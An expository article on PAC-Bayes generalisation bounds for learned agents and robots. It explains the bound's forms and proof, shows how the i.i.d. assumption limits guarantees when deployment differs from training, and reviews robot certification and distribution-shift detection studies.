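# PAC-Bayes guarantees for learned agents when deployment differs from training

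## The PAC-Bayes bound and its assumption of an i.i.d. sample

A PAC-Bayes bound is a theorem of statistical learning theory that gives an upper limit on how often a learned system will fail on new cases, such as "a failure rate of at most 8.9%", along with a level of confidence. The people who trained the system can calculate this limit from how often the system failed in training, how many training cases there were, and how far training moved the system from a starting point they had fixed beforehand. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", a term Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. "Bayes" refers to the probability distributions over candidate systems that the theorem uses, although using the theorem doesn't require applying Bayes' rule.

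John Shawe-Taylor and Robert Williamson published a first PAC-Bayes analysis in 1997, and David McAllester proved the first bounds of the modern kind soon after. In *Some PAC-Bayesian Theorems*, McAllester (1999) wanted to let designers build their expectations about a task into the method, as a Bayesian would, and still have a guarantee if those expectations were wrong.

Such a guarantee would be valuable for a deployed agent because it is available before deployment. But *Generalization Bounds* (Hellström, Durisi and colleagues, 2025) points out that a bound certifies performance on new data only if its assumptions are valid. The usual assumption is that the training cases are an i.i.d. sample, meaning they are drawn independently from a single probability distribution, and that the new cases come from the same distribution. This assumption often fails in deployment, for example when a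 robot moves to another building, users change how they write their prompts, or an attacker picks the inputs. How much of the guarantee remains depends on where the theorem uses the assumption.

### Risk, prior and posterior

Our example is a robot that carries crates across a warehouse. A policy is the rule by which the robot chooses its actions from what it observes. An episode is one attempt at the job, with its own floor plan, load and lighting. The loss is 1 if the robot fails in the episode and 0 if it succeeds, though any loss between 0 and 1 would do. Training episodes come from the training distribution D, and episodes after release come from the deployment distribution D′. The risk R(h) of a policy h is its expected loss over D, which here is its long-run failure rate. The empirical risk r(h) is its average loss on the n sampled training episodes.

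Only the empirical risk r(h) is observable. As Alquier (2024) remarks in *User-friendly Introduction to PAC-Bayes Bounds*, nobody can write down the distribution of the images or e-mails that a machine will meet, so we work from examples. This is a mild difficulty for a policy fixed before the episodes are collected, since r(h) will be close to the true risk R(h) once n is large. Training makes it worse, because the same episodes are used to choose the policy. Suppose fifty candidate policies each have a true failure rate of 7%, and their failures are independent. On 1,000 episodes, the luckiest of the fifty will typically show a failure rate of about 5%, so a trainer who picks it and reports that figure will understate its true failure rate by about two percentage points.

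The classical remedy is the union bound. The probability that at least one of fifty estimates is badly wrong is at most the sum of their separate probabilities, so each of those probabilities must be made fifty times smaller. This doesn't work for a neural network with real-valued weights, which has infinitely many possible policies. Alquier describes PAC-Bayes bounds as a generalisation of the union bound that can handle any set of policies, finite or infinite. In exchange, they apply to probability distributions over policies rather than single policies.

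The trainer fixes one such distribution, the prior P, before seeing the data, and chooses the other, the posterior Q, afterwards, using the data in any way. An agent with posterior Q draws a policy from Q and follows it. The Bayesian names are a little misleading. *PAC-Bayesian Stochastic Model Selection* (McAllester, 2003) assumes no relation between P and D, so a badly chosen prior makes the bound weak but not false. A good prior gives high probability to policies that turn out to do well. Q need not be the Bayesian posterior, as *PAC-Bayes Control* (Majumdar, Farid and Sonar, 2020) emphasises when it extends the theorem from classifiers to robot policies.

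The KL divergence KL(Q‖P) measures how far Q departs from P. It is the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) over policies h drawn from Q, in units called nats. It is zero when Q equals P and grows as Q concentrates on policies that are unlikely under P. If P gives each of fifty policies probability 1/50 and Q puts all its probability on one of them, the divergence is ln 50, or about 3.9. For a neural network whose weights have a Gaussian prior and a Gaussian posterior with the same spread σ, it is the squared distance between the two centres divided by 2σ², so it measures how far training moved the weights from the prior's centre.

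*Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification* (Catoni, 2007) gives another interpretation of the KL term. The best possible prior would be the average of the posteriors that training would produce across random draws of the sample. With that prior, the expected KL term equals the mutual information between the sample and the policy. Computing this prior requires knowing D, but the result shows that the KL term measures how much the policy depends on the particular episodes in the sample.

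The bound also depends on a confidence level 1 − δ, where δ is the probability, over the draw of the n episodes, that the sample is so unrepresentative that the bound is false.

### The bound in its two main forms

Write r(Q) and R(Q) for the averages of the empirical risk and the risk over policies drawn from Q. To compare two failure rates p and q, the theorem uses the "small" kl:

kl(p‖q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

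This is the KL divergence between two biased coins. It compares two numbers, here the failure rate in training with the true one, and it should not be confused with KL(Q‖P), which compares policies. The bound is then as follows. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of an i.i.d. sample of n episodes from D, for every posterior Q at once,

kl(r(Q)‖R(Q)) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / n

Matthias Seeger and John Langford proved the first version, according to the 2021 preprint of Alquier's survey, and people often call it Seeger's bound. The form above, valid for n of at least 8, comes from Maurer (2013), *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem*. The older form had ln(2n) in place of ln(2√n) and divided by n − 1. Maurer calls the improvement "not spectacular", but it looks better in terms of confidence. With 10,000 cases, a limit that had a 1-in-100 chance of being false under the older form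 has a chance of less than 1 in 10,000 under the newer one.

To turn the inequality into a limit on the failure rate, one looks for the largest q for which kl(r(Q)‖q) does not exceed the right-hand side. There is no neat formula for this q, but a computer finds it at once. The looser form avoids the search. By Pinsker's inequality, kl(p‖q) is at least 2(p − q)², and so

R(Q) ≤ r(Q) + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n)

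This is McAllester's square-root bound with Maurer's better constant. (In the 2003 original, the numerator is the KL term plus ln(1/δ) + ln n + 2, and the denominator is 2n − 1.) The square-root form is easy to read as a training failure rate plus a penalty, and easy to minimise by gradient descent, so Majumdar and colleagues train their robots on it and then compute the bound they report from the kl form.

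The two forms differ most when failures are rare. The penalty in the square-root form shrinks like 1/√n whatever the training failure rate, while the penalty in the kl form shrinks like 1/n when the agent never failed in training. The faster rate matters for neural networks because they often fit their training data perfectly.

Catoni's version uses a number λ that the trainer fixes in advance, and bounds R(Q) by r(Q) + λ/(8n) + (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))/λ. It has no √n term, but a poor choice of λ loosens the bound. The posterior that minimises this expression reweights each policy's prior probability by the factor exp(−λ r(h)), so a policy's weight falls exponentially as its training failures increase. This is a Gibbs distribution, and McAllester found that the best posterior for the square-root bound is of the same kind, at least among finitely many policies.

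Because the bound holds for every posterior Q simultaneously, the trainer can search over posteriors by any method, stop early, and still have a valid bound for the resulting Q.

### How the proof goes

The proof has three steps. For each policy h, let f(h) = n kl(r(h)‖R(h)), which is large when the sample misrepresents that policy.

The first step is a change of measure from P to Q. For any function f of the policy,

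average of f under Q ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln(average of exp(f) under P)

This is the Donsker–Varadhan inequality, and it has a short proof. Let G be the distribution that reweights P by exp(f). The right side minus the left side is then exactly KL(Q‖G), and a KL divergence is never negative. Since kl is convex, n kl(r(Q)‖R(Q)) is no larger than the average of f under Q. Putting the two together,

n kl(r(Q)‖R(Q)) ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln M

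where M is the average of exp(f) under the prior. M depends on the sample but not on Q. This is the reason that the bound can hold for all posteriors simultaneously.

Next, because M is never negative, Markov's inequality implies that M is at most its expected value divided by δ, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample. Maurer singles this out as the loosest step in the argument.

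What remains is to control the expected value of M, the "exponential moment", by showing that it is at most 2√n. Because P was fixed before the data came in, one may average over samples for each policy separately and only then average over policies. (A prior chosen after a look at the episodes would not permit this exchange.) So consider a single policy with risk R. The probability of k failures in n episodes is the binomial one,

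C(n,k) R^k (1 − R)^(n−k)

where C(n,k) counts the ways of placing k failures among n episodes. In that event,

exp(f) = (k/n)^k (1 − k/n)^(n−k) / (R^k (1 − R)^(n−k))

When the two are multiplied, every factor containing R cancels. The expected value is therefore the sum over k of C(n,k) (k/n)^k (1 − k/n)^(n−k), which is the same for every policy whose risk lies strictly between 0 and 1. Maurer uses Stirling's formula to show that this sum lies between √n and 2√n, and also shows that the expectation is no larger for losses between 0 and 1. Substituting 2√n/δ for M gives the theorem. Because the sum is at least √n, removing the √n from the bound would require a different proof.

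### Where the i.i.d. assumption enters

The first two steps hold for any data whatever. The i.i.d. assumption enters only in the third, and it enters in two places.

One assumption is that the episodes are independent. The binomial formula needs this because it multiplies together one probability per episode, so that the moment factorises. If every episode were a copy of the first, the empirical risk would be either 0 or 1, and the expected value of exp(f) would be (1 − R)^(1−n) + R^(1−n). This grows exponentially in n, whereas the theorem needs growth of order √n. Real data lie between full independence and exact copies. A thousand episodes recorded in ten shifts, with the same lighting throughout each shift, may carry little more information about lighting than ten episodes would. For the chains of dependent steps that reinforcement learning produces, *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning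 Trains Generalizable Policies* (Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues, 2026) keeps the change of measure and replaces the product with an inequality for Markov chains.

The other condition is that the episodes are identically distributed. The cancellation requires the same R in every factor. This R is the risk under D because D generated the episodes, and a sample mean estimates the expected loss only under the distribution that produced the sample.

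Catoni's monograph assumes that the n cases are independent but lets each have its own distribution. It defines the risk as the average of the error probabilities under those n distributions, and bounds on this risk still follow. With a hundred independent episodes from each of ten warehouses, the bounds would limit the average failure rate over those ten. They imply nothing about an eleventh warehouse, because the average doesn't include it.

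Neither half of the assumption concerns deployment, so applying the theorem to the robot after release requires a further premise, that D′ is the same as D. This premise is easy to overlook because ordinary descriptions of i.i.d. data tend to include it. Alquier, for instance, explains the assumption by calling the sample "typical examples" of what the machine will have to deal with in the future. In *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, Langford (2005) calls independent draws from D the theory's only unverifiable assumption and says the strength of every result rests on it. In Langford's example of rain forecasting, the weather on successive days is not independent, but independence seems a reasonable approximation for well-separated days. A post on Langford's weblog, *The State of Tight Bounds*, lists the independence assumption as a significant limitation because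 it is often not believable for natural learning problems.

### The KL term compares policies, not data

In the proof, "change of measure" refers to changing the distribution over policies from P to Q. The phrase can be misread as a change in the distribution over episodes, but that distribution is D throughout, and D′ never appears.

Suppose the warehouse robot fails whenever the floor is wet and never otherwise, and that 5% of the episodes under D have a wet floor. If the robot moves to a building where half the floors are wet, its failure rate rises to 50%. Recomputing the bound from the training records would still give the same value, because n, r(Q), P, Q and KL(Q‖P) have not changed. That value is still valid for D, but it doesn't bound the failure rate in the new building.

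A small KL term shows that training fitted little that was peculiar to the sample, so the training failure rate is a fair guide to the failure rate under D. It is not evidence of robustness to distribution shift. If Q equals P, the term is zero and the agent has learned nothing from the data, and there is no reason to expect it to cope well with wet floors. A large KL term is not evidence of fragility either. Training may have moved the policy a long way from the prior because the policy had to learn about wet floors.

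A guarantee under D′ needs information about how D′ relates to D, which the KL term does not provide. When Majumdar and colleagues extend their method to a changed environment, they add an assumption that limits the divergence of D′ from D. This can also be a KL divergence, but it compares the two data distributions rather than the posterior and prior.

### A worked example

In the example with fifty policies, the prior is uniform, and the trainer runs all fifty on 1,000 training episodes. The best policy fails on 50 episodes, or 5%. The trainer puts all the posterior mass on this policy and sets δ = 0.05. Then KL(Q‖P) = ln 50 ≈ 3.91 and ln(2√1000/0.05) ≈ 7.14, which sum to 11.05.

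The square-root form adds √(11.05/2000), or 7.4 percentage points, for a limit of about 12.4%. (McAllester's 2003 constants would give 13.9%.) The limit from the kl form is the largest q with kl(0.05‖q) ≤ 0.01105, which is about 8.9%. If the chosen policy had never failed in training, the limit would be 7.4% with the square-root form and 1.1% with the kl form.

The obvious alternative is a held-out bound, which uses fresh episodes that played no part in training or selection. The policy is fixed before the test, so there is no selection to correct for, and both the KL term and the √n term drop out. Langford derives from Chernoff's inequality that, with probability at least 1 − δ, kl(r‖R) ≤ ln(1/δ)/n, where r is now the failure rate on the fresh episodes. With 1,000 fresh episodes and again 50 failures, this gives an upper limit on R of about 6.9%. Langford recommends the exact binomial calculation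 over Chernoff's approximation, and that lowers the limit to about 6.3%.

| Method | Episodes for selection | Extra episodes for the test | Limit on failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAC-Bayes, square-root form | 1,000 | none | 12.4% |
| PAC-Bayes, kl form | 1,000 | none | 8.9% |
| Union bound over 50 policies, kl form | 1,000 | none | 8.0% |
| Held-out bound, kl form | 500 | 500 | 7.7% |
| Held-out bound, kl form | 1,000 | 1,000 | 6.9% |

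The PAC-Bayes certificate requires no additional data, since the same episodes serve for selection and certification. The held-out certificate in the last row needs twice as many episodes in all. Splitting the original 1,000 in half avoids the need for extra episodes and still gives a tighter limit than PAC-Bayes if the failure rate is 5% throughout, as the table assumes. But a policy chosen on 500 episodes may be worse, and a training rate of 5% for the best of fifty may, as above, rise to 7% on fresh episodes. Either effect would show up in the held-out failure rate and raise the limit.

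However, when there are finitely many policies and all the mass is on one of them, as in this example, the union bound is tighter than the PAC-Bayes bound, whose extra ln(2√n) term comes with a generality that the example does not use. That generality becomes useful when the posterior spreads over several policies. If ten of the fifty policies each failed on 5% of the episodes and Q were uniform over those ten, the KL term would fall from ln 50 to ln 5, and the kl form would give 8.4%. McAllester expects the largest gains where exponentially many models have similar error rates. With continuous weights, the simple union bound is not available.

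A held-out bound is valid only if the learner chooses its policy without knowledge of the test episodes. A trainer who looks at the result, adjusts the policy and tests again on the same episodes violates this condition. The PAC-Bayes bound holds for every Q at once, so it remains valid however many times the trainer adjusts Q using the same data, as long as P stays fixed.

In practice the two methods overlap. Seeger proposed splitting the sample, using the first part to build a good prior and applying the bound only to the second. The history of neural network certificates in Alquier's preprint suggests how much this can help. In 2017 Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy obtained the first non-vacuous PAC-Bayes bounds for deep networks, on the MNIST collection of handwritten digits. Their bounds were between 16% and 22%, for networks whose actual error was around 3%. María Pérez-Ortiz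 and colleagues later lowered the bound to 2.79%, against a test error of about 2%, using priors learned from a separate part of the data. Like a held-out bound, this approach requires setting aside some data for a single purpose.

### What a certificate covers

A certificate is the number that a bound gives for a particular trained system, together with its confidence level and assumptions. Suppose the robot's certificate is "a failure rate of at most 8.9%, with 95% confidence". It involves three kinds of probability, and each limits what we can conclude from it.

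First, the 8.9% is an average over episodes from D, so it does not limit the worst case if that case is rare enough under D. For example, the robot could always fail in one rarely visited aisle, and the certificate would give no assurance to a user who works there.

The bounded risk is also an average over policies drawn from Q. This made no difference in the worked example, where Q had all its mass on one policy, but in general it does. Suppose Q gives 90% of its weight to a policy that never fails and 10% to one that fails half the time. The average risk is 5%. An operator who draws a new policy for each episode will see failures in 5% of episodes in the long run, but one who draws a policy once and installs it permanently has a one-in-ten chance of installing the policy that fails half the time. Without further work, we can only bound the risk of a single draw by applying Markov's inequality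 again, which shows that the chance of its risk being at least twice the average is at most one half.

Finally, the 95% refers to the draw of the training sample. If many teams each drew their own 1,000 episodes from D and followed the whole procedure, at most about one in twenty would get a false certificate. Confidence intervals work the same way, and Langford presents all such results in those terms. The bound does not give a 95% probability that this robot's risk is below 8.9%, which would require a prior in the proper Bayesian sense. The calculation also leaves out the chance of meeting an unfamiliar building, so the remaining 5% does not cover it.

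### Certificates for a single policy

Most people want to deploy one policy rather than a distribution over policies, and several "derandomised" bounds serve this purpose. The most direct applies to a single policy h drawn from Q. Alquier's preprint proves one with the same form as Catoni's inequality above, but with ln(Q(h)/P(h)) in place of KL(Q‖P). The probability 1 − δ now covers the draw of the policy as well as the draw of the sample. Since KL(Q‖P) is the average of this logarithm over Q, the bound for a typical draw is about as tight as before. It is looser for an unlucky draw, where the policy is far more probable under Q than under P.

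Another option is to average the policies' outputs. If the loss is a convex function of the output, the averaged policy does at least as well as the random one, so the original bound also holds for it. But a loss of 1 for failure and 0 for success is not convex, and averaging can make an agent fail even when each policy would succeed. If half the policies steer left of a pillar and half steer right, the averaged policy drives into it.

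The third possibility is to let Q be a point mass on a single policy h, as in the example. This requires a discrete prior, one that gives positive probability to individual policies. The KL term is then ln(1/P(h)). The textbook *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) derives this special case. Under a continuous prior, such as a Gaussian over network weights, every individual policy has probability zero, so the KL term is infinite for any point mass and the bound is vacuous.

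A discrete prior is always available in principle, because a computer stores a network in finitely many bits, but it is hard to find one that gives the trained network a reasonable probability. Alquier considers a small network with about a million weights, each either +1 or −1, and 10,000 training images. A uniform prior over all such networks makes the KL term roughly 690,000 nats. Even with no training errors, the bound on the failure rate is several hundred per cent. McAllester calls log(1/P(h)) the "description length" of h, which suggests giving high prior probability to models that compress well, as later work on language models has done.

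## Robot policies certified on environments like those in training

PAC-Bayes theory developed around classifiers, which take one input and return one label. A robot's actions change the world, so what it sees next depends on what it has just done. Successive images from a flying drone, for example, are far from i.i.d. Majumdar and colleagues showed that the bound still applies to such a robot if we choose carefully what counts as one sample.

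### One environment is one case

Majumdar and colleagues treat each environment as one training example. An environment is everything outside the robot's policy that affects a run, such as the arrangement of obstacles, the object to grasp, the wind and the robot's starting position. The training set consists of n environments drawn i.i.d. from D. The policy and the environment together determine the whole run, which receives a single loss between 0 and 1. The environment replaces the classifier's input, the robot's trajectory replaces the label, and the loss is a function of the policy and the environment, as in the theorem.

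The guarantee holds even when time steps depend on each other, because the theorem requires independence only between environments, and the steps of a run enter only through the loss for one environment. The theorem doesn't restrict how that loss arises, so the dynamics can be nonlinear, the sensor can be a camera and the policy can be a neural network.

Because n is the number of environments, a thousand runs of a hundred steps each count as only 1,000 cases. The trainer also needs the loss of each candidate policy in each training environment. Fifty policies and 1,000 environments require 50,000 runs, so in practice the runs take place in a simulator. Majumdar and colleagues note that a trainer could use the real robot for tasks like grasping, where a failure does little damage.

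Some randomness, such as sensor noise, may remain even when the environment is fixed. The paper treats this noise as extra random parameters alongside the policy's own. These have the same distribution under the prior P and the posterior Q, so they add nothing to KL(Q‖P). For the guarantee to hold, the deployed robot must still meet noise from that same distribution, so stronger gusts at the deployment site change D′, as more clutter would.

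### Choosing the posterior

The trainer wants the Q that makes the bound smallest. With finitely many policies, Q is a list of weights that sum to one, and the training failure rate is a weighted average of the policies' separate failure rates. Majumdar and colleagues fix the penalty in the square-root bound, which sets a limit on KL(Q‖P), and then find the weights with the lowest training failure rate within that limit. This problem is convex, so a standard solver finds the best weights for each limit. Searching over about a hundred limits then gives the best bound overall. With 100 environments, each solution took about a twentieth of a second.

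For neural policies, which are harder to handle, the paper uses Gaussian distributions over the weights for both P and Q, and adjusts the mean and spread of Q by gradient descent. A loss that is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise gives no useful gradient, so the optimiser uses a smoother substitute, such as how close the robot came to an obstacle. The certificate still uses the original loss.

The average loss over Q has no formula either. After training, the authors draw a large number of policies from Q, run them all in the training environments and add an allowance for sampling error. This allowance also has a small chance of being wrong. In their experiments, the total chance of error is 1%, with 0.9% for the draw of environments and 0.1% for the draw of policies.

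### Obstacle avoidance and grasping

The main experiment uses a simulated ground vehicle that drives at 2.5 metres per second through a field of 20 to 40 cylinders. The vehicle measures distances along 20 rays and steers by a weighted sum of the inverse distances, so it turns more strongly away from nearer obstacles. The policy set contains 50 choices of weights, with a uniform prior. Each run lasts five seconds, and a collision counts as a failure. The certificates hold with 99% confidence, and tests in 100,000 fresh environments provide estimates of the true failure rates.

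| Training environments | Certified limit on failure rate | Estimated true failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17.8% | 8.7% |
| 500 | 13.5% | 8.4% |
| 1,000 | 12.1% | 8.8% |
| 10,000 | 9.6% | 8.3% |

The true failure rate hardly moves. Additional environments mostly improved what the authors could prove about the robot, rather than the robot itself.

The first row also shows why the penalty is needed. With 100 environments, the confidence term alone makes the right-hand side of the kl bound 0.076. Given the limit of 17.8%, the failure rate on the training environments must therefore have been below 5%. The true rate was 8.7%, so reporting the training figure would have understated it by almost four percentage points.

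However, anyone who can simulate 100,000 fresh environments has little need of a PAC-Bayes bound. A held-out bound from those runs would limit the failure rate in the last row to about 8.6% at the same confidence. The experiment is best read as a test of the method for problems where environments are scarce. The bound is computed from a limited set of simulated environments, then checked against many fresh ones.

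A policy with ten continuous parameters, trained on 100 environments, had a certified failure limit of 22.4% and an estimated true failure rate of about 7.5%. Compared with the fifty-policy version at the same sample size, its estimated failure rate was slightly lower, but its certified limit was noticeably higher. The KL term cannot exceed ln 50 with fifty policies and a uniform prior, whereas it has no upper bound with a Gaussian posterior.

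The grasping experiment is closer to modern practice. A neural network takes a depth image of an object and picks the position and angle of a simulated arm's grasp. Majumdar and colleagues kept the image-processing layers of an existing network and learned distributions over the last three layers. Their prior favoured grasps near the object's centre. They tried 750 grasps on every training object and rewarded the network for choosing a grasp close to the one that best tolerated errors in angle, so that the training signal would be smooth.

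With 2,000 objects from ShapeNet, a public collection of three-dimensional models, the certificate guaranteed a success rate of at least 70.6%. The policy succeeded on 82.0% of 1,000 unseen objects. An identical network trained without the PAC-Bayes penalty succeeded on about 78%, so in this case the penalty seems to have improved the policy's performance as well as its guarantee.

Part of the gap between 70.6% and 82.0% arises because the researchers estimated the average loss over Q from only 1,000 policies to limit computation. They suspected that more policies would tighten the bound. If the training failure rate was around 18%, the allowance for sampling error alone adds about five percentage points to the gap. A held-out bound from the 1,000 test objects would have guaranteed a success rate of roughly 78%.

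### The drone and its twenty flights

The same paper reports a hardware test in which a Parrot Swing, a 75-gram drone, flew at 2 metres per second through cylindrical obstacles in a netted area of 7 by 18 metres. Choosing among 100 steering policies using 1,000 simulated environments gave a guaranteed success rate of 88.6% with 99% confidence. The drone succeeded in 18 of 20 real flights.

Twenty flights are too few to confirm the guaranteed success rate of 88.6%, even though 90% of them succeeded. With two failures in twenty, the exact binomial lower bound on the success rate is 71.7% at 95% confidence, and 64% at the certificate's own confidence level of 99%. A drone with a true success rate of 80%, which would violate the guarantee, would do this well or better about one time in five. Even twenty successes would have given a lower bound of only 86.1% at 95% confidence. If the true rate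 is 90%, confirming 88.6% would take well over a thousand flights.

The guarantee applies to a distribution D over simulated environments, since all 1,000 training environments were simulated, and each environment includes the simulator's physics. The simulator moved the drone at constant speed and height, and modelled its turning with two constants fitted to measurements. The real flights came from a different distribution, D′, with real aerodynamics. The theorem's 99% confidence accounts for the chance of an unlucky draw of simulated environments, but not for errors in the fitted constants.

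The experiment made D′ more like D in one important respect. The drone has no sensor for detecting obstacles, so a motion-capture system tracked the drone and the cylinders, and a computer calculated what a depth sensor would have measured. The flights therefore tested how well the dynamics carried over from simulation to reality, but not how well a real sensor's measurements would.

A guarantee for real flights would need either training runs in real environments or an assumption about how much reality differs from the simulator. An extension in the same paper assumes that the difference between D and D′ is bounded.

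### Testing in deployment whether the certificate still applies

Another approach is to deploy the robot and check whether its performance is compatible with the certificate. *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2021) turns this check into a statistical test.

The test runs a single policy h, drawn from Q, so it needs a certificate for h itself, which a derandomised bound provides. This bound replaces KL(Q‖P) with the Rényi divergence of order 2, a stricter measure of how far Q departs from P, and replaces δ with (δ/2)³. With 10,000 environments and δ = 0.01, the change to δ raises the confidence term from about 10 nats to 21.

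Let B be the resulting upper limit on the risk R(h) under D, and let R′(h) be the risk of the same policy under D′. The null hypothesis is that R′(h) ≤ R(h), meaning that deployment is no worse than training. The robot then completes m runs in its new surroundings, with an average loss of r′. If r′ is greater than B, the p-value satisfies

p ≤ exp(−2m(r′ − B)²)

and if r′ is at most B, there is no evidence against the null hypothesis. The reasoning is short. If the certificate is true and deployment is no worse than training, then R′(h) is at most B. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the average of m independent runs exceeds its expected value by r′ − B or more. The limit on p holds with probability at least 1 − δ, because the certificate itself may be false.

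The second version of the test gives a confidence interval. With probability at least 1 − δ − δ′, where δ′ is a further allowance for an unlucky set of deployment runs,

R′(h) − R(h) ≥ r′ − B − √(ln(1/δ′)/2m)

The robot raises an alarm if the right-hand side is positive. Farid and colleagues set δ + δ′ to 5%, which limits the rate of false alarms to 5%.

The tests detect large shifts quickly. In one experiment, a robot arm trained to grasp mugs, with a certified failure rate of at most 10%, was given bowls instead. After one failed grasp the p-value is at most 0.20, and after two in a row it is at most 0.04. The tests flagged the bowls after four attempts in simulation and three on the real arm, and raised no alarm for mugs. Another experiment scattered the mugs over increasingly wide areas. With ten mugs at each setting, the tests on the real arm raised an alarm once the range reached half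 a metre.

Smaller shifts take many more runs to detect, because the number of runs needed grows with the inverse square of the excess loss. At the 5% level, ten runs suffice only if the average loss exceeds B by at least 0.39. An excess of 0.10 requires 150 runs.

In the drone experiments, the loss rose from 0 to 1 as the drone came closer than 30 centimetres to an obstacle. Farid and colleagues flew ten trials on a course with narrower gaps than in training, and neither test raised an alarm. The reported upper bound on the p-value was 0.19, which by the formula above means the average loss was about 0.29 higher than the certified limit. Those ten flights would give an operator reason to worry, but the test would raise an alarm only after about eighteen flights with that average loss.

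### Why the test reacts only to harmful shifts

The formula uses only the losses from deployment. If the lighting changes and the robot still performs well, r′ stays low and the tests don't flag the change. Two common detectors, maximum softmax probability and MaxLogit, instead look for unusual patterns in a network's output scores. On a course with four randomly placed obstacles, where the policy did about as well as in training, these detectors flagged 100% and 98.6% of the sets of trials, while the new tests flagged 0.1%.

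Wind is the opposite case. A fan blowing at up to about 5 metres per second made the drone fly worse, and both tests raised an alarm when the fan was at full strength. The depth images contain no trace of the wind, so a detector that examines only the policy's outputs has no information about it. In the simulations, however, output-based detectors flagged more of the mildly harmful shifts than the loss-based tests did, though they also raised many false alarms.

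The absence of an alarm is only weak evidence that nothing is wrong. The test compares r′ with B rather than with the unknown R(h), so risk can be higher in deployment than in training without triggering an alarm, as long as it stays below B. This is reasonable if the operator cares only about the certified bound. But even a risk above B can go undetected for many runs, as may have happened on the course with narrow gaps.

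Farid and colleagues also provide a test that can declare the deployment environments safe, meaning no worse than those in training. The test requires the deployment losses to be clearly below a lower bound on R(h). It can therefore reassure an operator whose new site is much easier than the training environments, but if D′ is the same as D, it usually returns "unknown".

The stated error rates are for a batch of runs whose size the operator fixes in advance. Checking after every run and stopping at the first alarm raises the chance of a false alarm, and Farid and colleagues leave this online setting to future work. They also acknowledge the more basic limitation that the robot has to incur losses before the test can count them. A dropped bowl does little harm, but a crashed drone or a collision with a person can do a lot. They suggest using predicted losses instead, though the guarantee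 would then depend on the predictor working under D′.

### Tighter certificates from better priors

Much of the work that followed PAC-Bayes Control kept the assumption that D′ equals D and looked for better priors. In *Probably Approximately Correct Vision-Based Planning using Motion Primitives*, Veer and Majumdar (2020) split the sample as Seeger had proposed. They used the first part to train a Gaussian prior over a neural network's weights, drew a finite set of policies from that prior, and used the second part to choose the posterior by convex optimisation. For a simulated drone that plans from depth images, 4,000 environments gave a certified upper bound of 21.6% on the average loss, which was estimated to be 18.4%. For a four-legged robot on slopes of up to 35 degrees, the bound was 20.7% and the estimate 17.8%.

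In *Generalization Guarantees for Imitation Learning*, Ren, Veer and Majumdar (2020) built the prior from human demonstrations. They trained a neural network to compress the demonstrated behaviour into a few numbers whose values determine how the robot does the task, such as where on the rim it grasps a mug. The prior is a distribution over those numbers, and further training shifts it towards the values that work best in a fresh set of environments. The demonstrations affect only the prior, so they may come from a different distribution than D, but the fresh environments must come from D.

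Agarwal, Veer and colleagues (2021), in *Stronger Generalization Guarantees for Robot Learning by Combining Generative Models*, went further and built the prior from synthetic environments. To train a robot arm to handle mugs, they generated fifty sets of hollow cylinders and trained one policy on each set. The prior was uniform over the fifty policies, and simulated runs with 500 ShapeNet mugs determined the posterior. The structure is the same as in the previous section's fifty-policy example, except that each policy is a neural network.

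| Task | Certificate from | Training environments | Guaranteed success | Success in new simulations | Success on hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasping mugs | Ren and colleagues | 500 | 93.0% | 98.4% | 74 of 75 |
| Grasping mugs | Agarwal and colleagues | 500 | 94.6% | not reported | 29 of 30 |
| Pushing boxes, easy | Ren and colleagues | 1,000 | 88.8% | 93.7% | 39 of 45 |
| Pushing boxes, hard | Ren and colleagues | 1,000 | 79.1% | 86.4% | 36 of 45 |
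| Indoor navigation | Ren and colleagues | 1,000 | 74.1% | 79.9% | not tested |

The easy box-pushing task is the only case in the table where hardware results fell below the guarantee. The three sets of 15 trials had success rates of 80.0%, 86.7% and 93.3%, against a guarantee of 88.8%. Ren and colleagues suspect that imperfect depth images from the real camera and small differences in dynamics caused the shortfall. This is plausible, but chance could also explain it, since a policy with a true success rate of exactly 88.8% would succeed in 12 or fewer of 15 trials almost a quarter of the time. The comparison with simulation is slightly stronger evidence of a real difference. At the simulated rate of 93.7%, a policy would have only about a 6% chance of 39 or fewer successes in 45 independent trials.

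In the drone experiments of Agarwal and colleagues, synthetic environments helped most when other data were scarce. With 980 environments from D, their limit on the average loss was 20.9%, compared with 29.8% for the data-splitting method of Veer and Majumdar. With 4,480 environments, the limits were 16.8% and 21.5%. The best synthetic courses had 30 obstacles each, while courses from D had 23. An inaccurate model of the environment can evidently produce a better prior than an accurate one, perhaps because practice on harder courses helps on easier ones.

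The loss in these drone results is the fraction of the planned flight that remains when the drone hits something, so the collision rate can be much higher than the average loss. A drone that always crashed nine tenths of the way through would have an average loss of only 10%. Agarwal and colleagues interpret their limit of 16.8% on the average loss as successful flight through at least 83.2% of new environments, but this doesn't follow from a loss of that kind.

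### The approach in 2025 and 2026

Recent work extends the approach to other kinds of learning and control, including lifelong learning, in which an agent meets one task after another. Zitouni and colleagues cite a 2025 conference paper on this topic, *Statistical Guarantees for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning using PAC-Bayes Theory*. If we apply the reduction at this level, each task counts as one case, and the tasks must be i.i.d. draws. That condition fails if the tasks become harder as the agent improves.

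*PAC-Bayesian Certificates for Quadratic Closed-Loop Control* (2026) applies the theory to a classical control engineering problem with a quadratic loss. This loss has no upper limit, so a theorem for losses between 0 and 1 doesn't apply directly. The paper instead uses a bound that restricts how heavy the tail of the loss can be. The paper describes the population risk as "the performance after deployment", which is correct only when D′ equals D.

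In *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning*, Sun, Bilaloglu and colleagues (2026) focus on how robots gather data. They call the violation of the i.i.d. assumption a critical issue because a robot's observations along its path are strongly correlated. Majumdar and colleagues avoided this problem by counting each environment as one sample, but it still arises when a robot has to learn from the individual observations of a single run. Sun and colleagues review a remedy called ergodic control, which plans the robot's motion so that over time it visits places in proportion to a chosen distribution. This can bring the observations closer to an i.i.d. sample from that distribution.

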